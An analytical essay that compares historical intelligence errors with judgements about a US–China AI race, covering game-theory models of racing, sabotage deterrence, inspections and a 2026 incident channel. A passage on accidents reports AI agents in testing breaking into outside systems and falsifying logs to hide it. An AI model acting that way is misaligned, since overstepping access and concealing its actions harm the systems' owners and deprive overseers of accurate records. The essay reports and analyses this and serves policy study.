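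A presidential commission reported in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than analysts had expected, and the analysts' determination not to underestimate Iraq again influenced their later judgements.

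Better information began to arrive before the invasion of Iraq. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles by March 2003. Officials who were already sure the weapons existed could explain this by saying Iraq was good at hiding them, much as Team B had explained the lack of evidence for Soviet submarine detectors.

### Sorting the errors

| Case | What people misjudged | Direction | What would have helped most |
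|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | Capability and the decision to build | Too high | Better collection |
| Bomber and missile gaps | Number of long-range weapons | Too high | Better collection |
| The same years | Number of medium-range weapons | Too low | Better reasoning |
| Team B | Intent and the pace of production | Too high | Better reasoning |
| Soviet biological weapons | Capability and intent | Too low | Better collection |
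| RYaN, Soviet view of America | Intent | Too high | Better reasoning |
| Able Archer, American view of Soviet fear | How the other side saw an exercise | Too low | Both |
| Fifth Generation | Capability | Too high | Better reasoning |
| Iraq | Capability | Too high | Both |

Errors about capability were usually easier to correct than errors about intent. Photographs of an empty field or a half-built reactor changed people's minds, although correction took almost four years for the missile gap and more than 15 years for biological weapons. Photographs could not show Soviet aims in 1976, and the best evidence about them arrived after the Soviet Union had collapsed, too late to influence the decisions that Team B had tried to change.

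Analysts can sometimes make an estimate much more accurate without a new source, if they are willing to consider that a rival's public statement might be true. In January 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that he had 3,624,000 troops, about 700,000 fewer than the American estimate. The CIA asked the armed services to justify their figures in detail, and often they could not. By May the agencies had accepted Khrushchev's number as "substantially correct".

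A dissent is useful only if someone examines the reasons for it. The Army and Navy were closer to the truth than the other agencies on Soviet missiles, and the Department of Energy was right about Iraq's aluminium tubes. But Air Force Intelligence repeatedly dissented on missiles and was usually further from the truth than the majority. It was closer than the majority on whether the Soviets would build a new medium bomber, since they went on to build the Backfire. Always trusting the dissenter, or always trusting the most alarmed agency, would have failed about as often as it worked.

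Correcting for the last mistake can also cause the next one. American analysts overestimated the Soviet ICBM force around 1960 and then, as Wallop complained, underestimated it as it grew later in the decade. They underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before 1991 and overestimated them in 2002. The direction of a past error is therefore poor evidence about the direction of the next.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

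Several writers have applied these cases to AI, and most chose the missile gap. The Bulletin uses it and the feared German bomb to caution against "frothier warnings" of an AI gap with China. *Do We Have an AI Gap* likens Senator Dave McCormick's concern about Chinese dominance to the talk of a missile gap, which helped justify large defence budgets before anyone had checked the facts. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, has also drawn the comparison with the bomber and missile gaps. The Air Force's intelligence branch made the highest missile estimates.

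The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* compares the surprise over DeepSeek to the surprise over Sputnik and argues that governments can struggle to tell how far a rival has advanced. It notes that a secret nuclear test was much easier to detect than an AI breakthrough would be. On this view, a country could underestimate a rival as easily as overestimate it.

Anyone can test many of the leading Chinese models, which is the most important difference from the missile gap. In 1958 no American could count Soviet missiles, but in July 2026 the British and American institutes published hacking results for Kimi K3 a week after its release. An error as large as 500 missiles instead of four would be very hard to sustain about a model that researchers can run themselves. The remaining disagreements are smaller but harder to end. Unlike a missile count, the size of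 a lag depends on which skills testers value, so careful testers can still disagree about it.

Public tests also leave out models that a rival has not released. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec says China has models that are not public, so the real gap "may be smaller or larger" than comparisons suggest. Analysts judging those models are closer to the position of US analysts estimating Soviet missile numbers in 1960 than in late 1961.

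Companies now hold much of the evidence that governments used to collect. During the dispute over the Backfire bomber, the CIA and the Air Force could both study the same secret photographs. Today a lab may be the only organisation with records of how a foreign group used its models. Governments can still put political pressure on companies that hold evidence. An engineer at McDonnell Douglas, which analysed the bomber for the CIA, said that the head of Air Force Intelligence had threatened the company's F-15 fighter contract unless it changed its numbers, which the company refused to do.

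Outsiders can sometimes check official claims with very little evidence. In the late 1970s the aviation writer Bill Sweetman and a colleague used a grainy magazine photograph of a Backfire bomber to estimate that it carried 50 tonnes of fuel, too little for the range that the Air Force claimed. The true figure was 54 tonnes. Independent groups that track AI models have much better evidence, at least for models that anyone can use.

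AI also changes faster than missile forces did. The agencies took almost four years, from December 1957 to September 1961, to correct their main error about ICBMs. Even at the slowest of METR's growth rates, the length of task that AI models can complete would double about seven times in that period. A correction that slow would be nearly useless, because it would describe models that nobody used any more. But rapid change also makes errors in forecasts apparent sooner. A prediction that Chinese models will overtake American ones within six months, for example, can soon be checked.

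The famous cases may also exaggerate how often warnings are false. A false alarm embarrasses officials and leads to an inquiry, while a correct warning may lead to precautions that prevent the harm, so few people remember it. Suppose governments issue 20 warnings and half are right. If historians write about eight of the ten false alarms but only two of the ten correct warnings, 80% of the warnings readers know about will be false. The seven cases here have the same problem because people study them as failures. Readers can learn from them how judgements go wrong, but can't use them to estimate how likely the next warning is to be wrong.

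The most relevant case depends on the claim. Someone who cites China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 as proof that it will do so is repeating the reasoning about Japan's Fifth Generation. A claim about the number of advanced chips in Chinese data centres is closer to the missile gap, since better intelligence collection could largely settle it. Secret military work inside companies that look civilian is more like Biopreparat, where a lack of public evidence did not mean there was no programme, and governments learned the truth only when people who had done the work talked.

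## How a misreading leads to racing or attack, and what can correct it

A government that misjudges a rival may start an arms race it doesn't need or attack a country that meant it no harm. This can happen even if both sides would rather hold back, because each has to guess what the other will do.

### How two cautious states end up racing

Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to restrain their most powerful AI projects or race ahead, without first seeing the other's decision. The table shows how good each outcome is for the state making the choice.

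| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | 4 | 0 |
| This state races | 3 | 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best because it spares them the expense and danger of a race. Restraining alone is the worst outcome. If a state thinks the other will restrain with probability q, restraint is worth 4q on average. Racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), which equals 2 + q. Restraint is at least as good as racing when

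4q ≥ 2 + q

so q must be at least two thirds.

A small error in q can therefore change the decision. If American analysts put the chance of Chinese restraint at 75%, restraint is worth 3 and racing 2.75, so the United States holds back. If they put it at 60%, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so it races. China sees this and races too, and both states get 2 when they could have had 4. The analysts who doubted China will then think they were right, even though their forecast helped cause the race.

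Each state also has to guess how the other judges its intentions. Suppose Chinese leaders are 90% sure that Washington prefers mutual restraint, but see a 40% chance that Washington has wrongly decided that China is bent on racing. The chance of American restraint is then 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, which is too low for China to hold back, so it races. Even complete proof of America's peaceful aims would raise the chance only to 60%, still too low. Chinese leaders also need evidence that American analysts have not misjudged China.

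### Does a state gain by racing alone?

If the 3 and the 4 in the table are swapped, racing alone becomes the best outcome. Racing then beats restraint whether the other state holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0). This is a prisoner's dilemma. No evidence about the rival's intentions would change a state's choice, so only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, could help.

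*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence would be the first version of the game, called a trust dilemma. It starts from what people who want America to race already assume, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and care most about survival. Under those assumptions, a rival has reason to attack before the project is finished. An AI that could defeat any army would also be a mortal danger to its developer if the developer lost control of it. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country, which could end its democracy.

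Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint a value of 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and showing restraint alone 0. If the rival shows restraint, a state gains 8 by doing the same instead of racing. If the rival races, a state loses 1 by not racing too. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the rival will show restraint is above 1/(1 + 8), or about 11%. They conclude that the two states could cooperate even if they could check on each other only imperfectly.

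That low threshold depends on restraining alone being only slightly worse than a race. Someone who believes in a decisive military advantage would probably disagree:

| Value of restraining alone | Value of mutual racing | Chance of the rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11% |
| −20 | 1 | 72% |
| −100 | 1 | 93% |
| −100 | −90 | 56% |

In the last row, a race is nearly as bad as being dominated, because it may end in war or in an AI that nobody controls. People who disagree about racing often disagree about how bad a race is compared with being dominated, even if they have the same opinion of China.

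Katzke and Futerman show how a government could choose to race despite a danger to all humanity. Suppose American leaders think that if they build a superintelligence, there is a 10% chance they will lose control of it. They think that if they don't, there is a 20% chance China will build one, and they consider that outcome just as bad. They will build it, because 10% is the smaller risk. If better intelligence about China lowered the 20% to 5%, they would be wiser to hold back.

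A leader who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 1% and expects to win the race would see a prisoner's dilemma, and the two governments might not be playing the same game. The argument against racing is most persuasive to people who accept all its assumptions. Those who expect AI to bring only gradual advantages can reject it, but they also have less reason to want a race to superintelligence.

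### When more information makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) finds that rivals can be less safe when they know more about each other's capabilities. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The winner's safety level, between 0 and 1, is the probability that its AI works safely. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

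In a race between two teams, knowledge of the teams' capabilities can raise the chance of disaster. Suppose each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, full safety would reduce it by 1, and each team thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows either capability, the best choice for both is a safety level of 50%, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead. With a lead of 0.1, it chooses 10%, because at any higher level the other team could overtake it by dropping all precautions. The average lead is one third, so the chance of disaster averages 67%.

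The result also depends on how hostile the teams are. If each considers the other's victory only half as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero when the teams have no information, and from 67% to 42% when they do. A team that wrongly believes its rival is malicious will therefore take more risks with its own AI.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that rivals who learn they are close take more risks, but those who learn they are far apart may take fewer. In the two-team case, the lead is above 0.5 a quarter of the time, and the leader then chooses more safety than it would have chosen without knowing the gap. The disputed estimates of China's lag could therefore affect how much risk each side takes. A report that China is six weeks behind could cause both countries to hurry, while a report that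 it is a year behind might let American labs take time for more tests.

These models deal with information about capability, so they are little help in predicting what would happen if each side could see the other's safety work or learn that the other was less hostile than it had feared.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, also contains opposing views on the effect of speed. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in effect that a fast race leads companies and governments to cut corners. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but states that fear an attack or theft have strong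 reasons to hide their progress.

### When fear of losing leads to an attack

A state that expects to lose a race might launch a preventive attack to stop its rival from winning. Suppose that rival AI dominance would do the state 100 units of harm. An attack on the rival's data centres has a 40% chance of preventing this and would bring retaliation that does 25 units of harm. If p is the chance of dominance without an attack, the expected harm is 100p from waiting and 25 + 60p from attacking, so attacking is better when p is above 62.5%. A government that puts p at 30% will wait, and one that puts it at 80% will attack. The second government might be wrong about how far ahead its rival is, or about what the rival would do with its lead.

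Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could race without running this risk, and find a problem with each. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. The United States might hide its project, but the data centres, power supply and staff would be hard to conceal. China might expect to win, but that would mean a race so close that neither side had time for safety. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which the players who were behind regularly started military conflicts. The game is weak evidence of what a government would do, because players risk nothing by going to war.

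In the RAND volume, Karl Mueller gives several reasons why China might not attack even if it was losing the AI race. Chinese leaders might prefer to be "fast followers", letting American companies do the expensive research, then copying it and putting it to use sooner. In that case, an attack would destroy the work they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control a powerful AI belonging to a private company. Mueller doesn't expect artificial general intelligence before the 2030s and thinks it will take years to spread through armies and economies, which would leave time for other responses, though less if it arrives sooner.

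James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed another chapter, argues that a country with a well-protected nuclear force could still deter an opponent with far better AI. A country that can do so has much less to fear from falling behind in AI. To disarm it, the attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden weapon at about the same time, with no realistic way to rehearse. If there were 200 targets and a 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all would be about 13%. The defender could also add decoys, or move its missile submarines to inland waters such as Lake Baikal.

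Mueller cautions, however, that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. He mentions that Japan started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive war is. A planned peacetime attack seems unlikely while each side trusts its nuclear forces. The greater danger is a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, in which leaders who already expect a war also come to fear that the other side's AI could disarm them.

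### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the fear of attack to prevent a race. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence must expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. They believe states are already in this situation because AI projects are easy to spy on and damage.

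A state could respond to a threatening project in steps of increasing severity:

1. Spy on the developer's offices, devices and messages.
2. Secretly damage training runs or make the chips fail more often.
3. Launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Attack them with missiles or other weapons.
5. Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues want both sides to know these steps in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, leaving them unfortified, and allowing inspections to show which ones serve only ordinary customers. In their view, a standoff would discourage attempts at dominance and delay superintelligence until the states had agreed on safer ways to build it.

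Deterrence works only if a state can tell when its rival is getting close to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that neither side can do so reliably. Chips and data centres are visible, but a better algorithm is harder to see and may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. Progress might also come too quickly for spies to report it, or in many laboratories at once. Spying could also raise tensions, because a rival can't tell whether a spy wants to monitor its project or steal from it.

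Even a fairly good warning system would produce many false alarms. Suppose that one in 20 large AI projects is an attempt at dominance, and that a warning system detects 90% of these but also raises the alarm for 10% of ordinary projects. Of every 1,000 projects, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95. If a government sabotaged every flagged project, about two thirds of its targets would be projects that threatened nobody, and the victims might retaliate.

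Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that MAIM's threat isn't credible. In his view, neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without using nuclear weapons, and neither has an obvious point at which to act. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by attacking first, whereas MAIM requires both to be ready to do so.

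The objection about targets applies less to covert sabotage, which might need only one insider or one flaw in a company's software. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which gives a saboteur cover. But this unpredictability also means that a lab whose training run fails by accident may suspect a foreign saboteur, and that suspicion would grow the more seriously both sides took MAIM.

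Mazarr would replace the threat with formal promises not to attack each other's AI progress, better intelligence, continued investment and, above all, resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and keep working. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so there would be no single moment when a state could seize control. If he is wrong, his plan would offer less protection. But most resilience measures, such as better network security and backup systems, would be useful whether progress was fast or slow, and would frighten a rival much less than preparations for sabotage.

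### When an accident looks like an attack

AI agents can also harm another country without being ordered to. During 2026, agents that American labs were testing or training got into outside systems. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, some of them falsified logs to hide what they had done, and Australia said that one had breached a government health data portal. As an American ally, Australia had good reason to accept that the breach was an accident.

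If the system had belonged to a Chinese hospital or ministry, investigators in Beijing might have seen many coordinated intrusions from American servers and a deliberate effort to hide them. They would also have known that the developer worked with the Pentagon. *Beyond the AI Race*, which Xiao wrote at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that "what is, in fact, a failure may be perceived as intent." Because AI acts quickly, officials may also have to respond before they know who or what was responsible.

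Concealment used to be strong evidence of a deliberate attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers hide their tracks 90% of the time and that concealment occurs in only 5% of accidents. If investigators initially thought an attack and an accident equally likely, finding concealment would raise the probability of an attack to 95%. If AI agents conceal their actions in half of all accidents, the same finding would raise it to only 64%. An analyst who still used the 5% figure would be far too sure that someone had ordered the intrusion.

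A rival government could also mistake a deliberate attack for an AI agent acting on its own. Once everyone knows that agents can break into systems by themselves, a government that ordered an attack can blame an agent. To tell the difference, investigators would need evidence from inside the lab, such as the agent's instructions and the test records. A rival government can't normally get these unless the lab or its government hands them over, and it might suspect that they had been altered. Misreadings of this kind resemble the Soviet alarm over NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983, except that NATO knew what its own forces were doing, while a lab may not know this about its agents.

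### Signals of restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They compare four kinds of costly signal, all of which become less convincing if AI might bring lasting dominance.

| Signal | How it works | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Breaking a promise later would be costly | A public promise to respect other countries' sovereignty | A dominant state may no longer care about its reputation |
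| Sunk cost | The state pays now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops to show resolve | An aggressive state would also pay to avoid being attacked |
| Installment cost | The state pays later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad to show commitment to an ally | The same as for a sunk cost |
| Reducible cost | The state pays now but recovers the money by keeping its promise | Assets placed in escrow, which it loses if it breaks its word | The deposit may have to be enormous |

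Sunk costs are a weak signal of peaceful intent because an aggressive state may be willing to give up more than a peaceful one for a reputation for restraint. Both want to avoid a preventive attack because war is terrible, but the aggressive state also wants to avoid one because it expects to dominate everyone later.

Most penalties are too small to outweigh the possible shift in power. If an aggressive state expected to gain 100 units from dominance, a loss of reputation worth 20 wouldn't stop it, and an escrow deposit would have to be worth more than 100. Very rapid economic growth could also make a deposit that seems huge today trivial later.

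A state's aims may also change. Suppose Chinese leaders are 95% sure that the current American government is peaceful, but see a 15% chance that each presidential election will bring in an aggressive one. They would then put the chance that America stays peaceful through three elections at about 58% (0.95 × 0.85³), which is too low for restraint in the first game above. Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy can help because it gives both sides fresh evidence as leaders change.

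They also consider making domination impossible instead of merely harder. American developers could build AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, or that lack the skills to do so. A weak version is possible now, because developers could add respect for sovereignty to the documents they already write to describe how their models should behave. But users often get around a model's refusals, and anyone with the weights can cheaply remove them. A model that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that others could use to design them, or help build a successor without the same limits.

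Patell and Guest accept that no single measure would be enough, but hope that several together might be. The measures might also be temporary, since a rival that expects to catch up in five years needs reassurance only for those five years. This makes restraint more practical than it first appears, but nobody can know whether a signal has worked until a rival has had a reason to attack and decided against it.

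### Checking what a rival is doing

Inspections could replace some of this guesswork if they were good enough. In the first game, suppose an inspection detects a secret race with probability d and never accuses an innocent state. After a clean report, the chance that the other side is restraining itself has to be at least two thirds.

| Chance of restraint before the inspection | Share of secret races the inspection must detect |
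|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 20% | 88% |
| 10% | 94% |

Katzke and Futerman are right that verification needn't be perfect. Inspections that miss half of all secret races would be enough for states that start out thinking a rival is as likely as not to be racing in secret. But deeply suspicious states would need a very good system, and they are also the least likely to admit inspectors. False accusations would make things worse, since a wrongly accused state would have less reason to keep to the agreement.

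Katzke and Futerman describe a trade-off that has prevented many arms control agreements. Inspectors must see enough to catch a violation, but if they see too much, they learn military secrets. The problem is worst for technology whose civilian and military uses look alike and are closely connected, as they are for most AI. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be an exception. It would need unusually large data centres, visible to satellites, and the rest of the economy wouldn't depend on it until it succeeded.

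This distinction is hard to draw today because companies train their next commercial models in the same huge data centres that a superintelligence project would need. Satellites can show that a building is large and uses a lot of power, but not what the chips inside are doing. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips.

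In the final chapter of the RAND volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe consider AI badly suited to traditional arms control. They propose that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel and agree on ways to make military systems recognizable, such as separate hardware or watermarks that others can check. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from profitable markets. An army's reason to make its AI recognizable is less clear, unless it expects the other side to comply and can check that it does.

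Another idea, suggested by Hendrycks and colleagues, is to have an AI program inspect a facility's code on site and report only whether it complied with the rules. Unlike a human inspector, the program couldn't leave with commercial or military secrets. They call the idea speculative, and the two governments would first have to agree on who writes the program and how to make sure nobody has tampered with it.

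Outside evaluators could begin sooner, since labs already give some of them access, as Anthropic did with METR. They can correct a lab's view of its own models but would do less to reassure Beijing, which has little reason to treat American evaluators as neutral. Xiao suggests technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, and joint exercises in responding to a system failure. These would let each country judge the other's methods without seeing its most secret models.

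Katzke and Futerman think that political will is a greater obstacle than technology. That may be true of satellites and audits, but the more demanding forms of verification don't exist yet. Leaders who wanted an agreement now would have to accept a considerable chance of missing a violation.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun with a much simpler step than inspections. After President Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, they announced regular talks on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), which argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

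The two announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), already differ in their wording. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", with the next exchange due by November. China's State Council wrote of an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". President Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, but most researchers use the term for systems far more capable than people. An official who understood it in the researchers' sense might not report an accident with an ordinary coding agent. Xiao had recommended talks about terminology for this kind of reason.

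The leaders also seem to want different things from the talks. Xi spoke of keeping AI "always under human control", while Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump added that China took the same position. Neither leader committed to slowing down in these remarks.

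The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side must disclose, the Greek outlet InfoCom noted. Experts suggested to VOA how it might be used. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent entering another country's systems without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson wanted the warning to reach both leaders quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems.

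Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Without such a rule, the channel could make misreadings worse. Suppose a country would promptly warn its rival after 60% of accidents, but would falsely claim an accident after only 5% of deliberate attacks. If the rival initially thought an accident and an attack equally likely, a prompt warning would raise its estimate of the chance of an accident to 92%, and silence would lower it to 30%. The rival would then suspect an attack even if the government was silent only because its own company had not reported the accident.

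A warning would also be less convincing if attackers learned to use the channel to pass off attacks as accidents. If they sent false warnings after 40% of attacks, a warning would raise the probability that an incident was an accident to only 60%. Governments could make honest warnings more convincing by sending them before the victim noticed anything and including technical details the victim could check. Both steps would be embarrassing, and the details might reveal how a lab works. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

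Even a reliable channel would correct only some misreadings. A government could use it to show that an intrusion was an accident, but not that it had stopped racing or that its future leaders would be peaceful. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that the summit's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He said China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

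In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the work had begun. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. If Chinese and American testers used some of the same methods, they could discuss the same results, even if they disagreed about them. Bessent said the governments "are establishing" the incident channel, which suggests that it was not yet ready for use.
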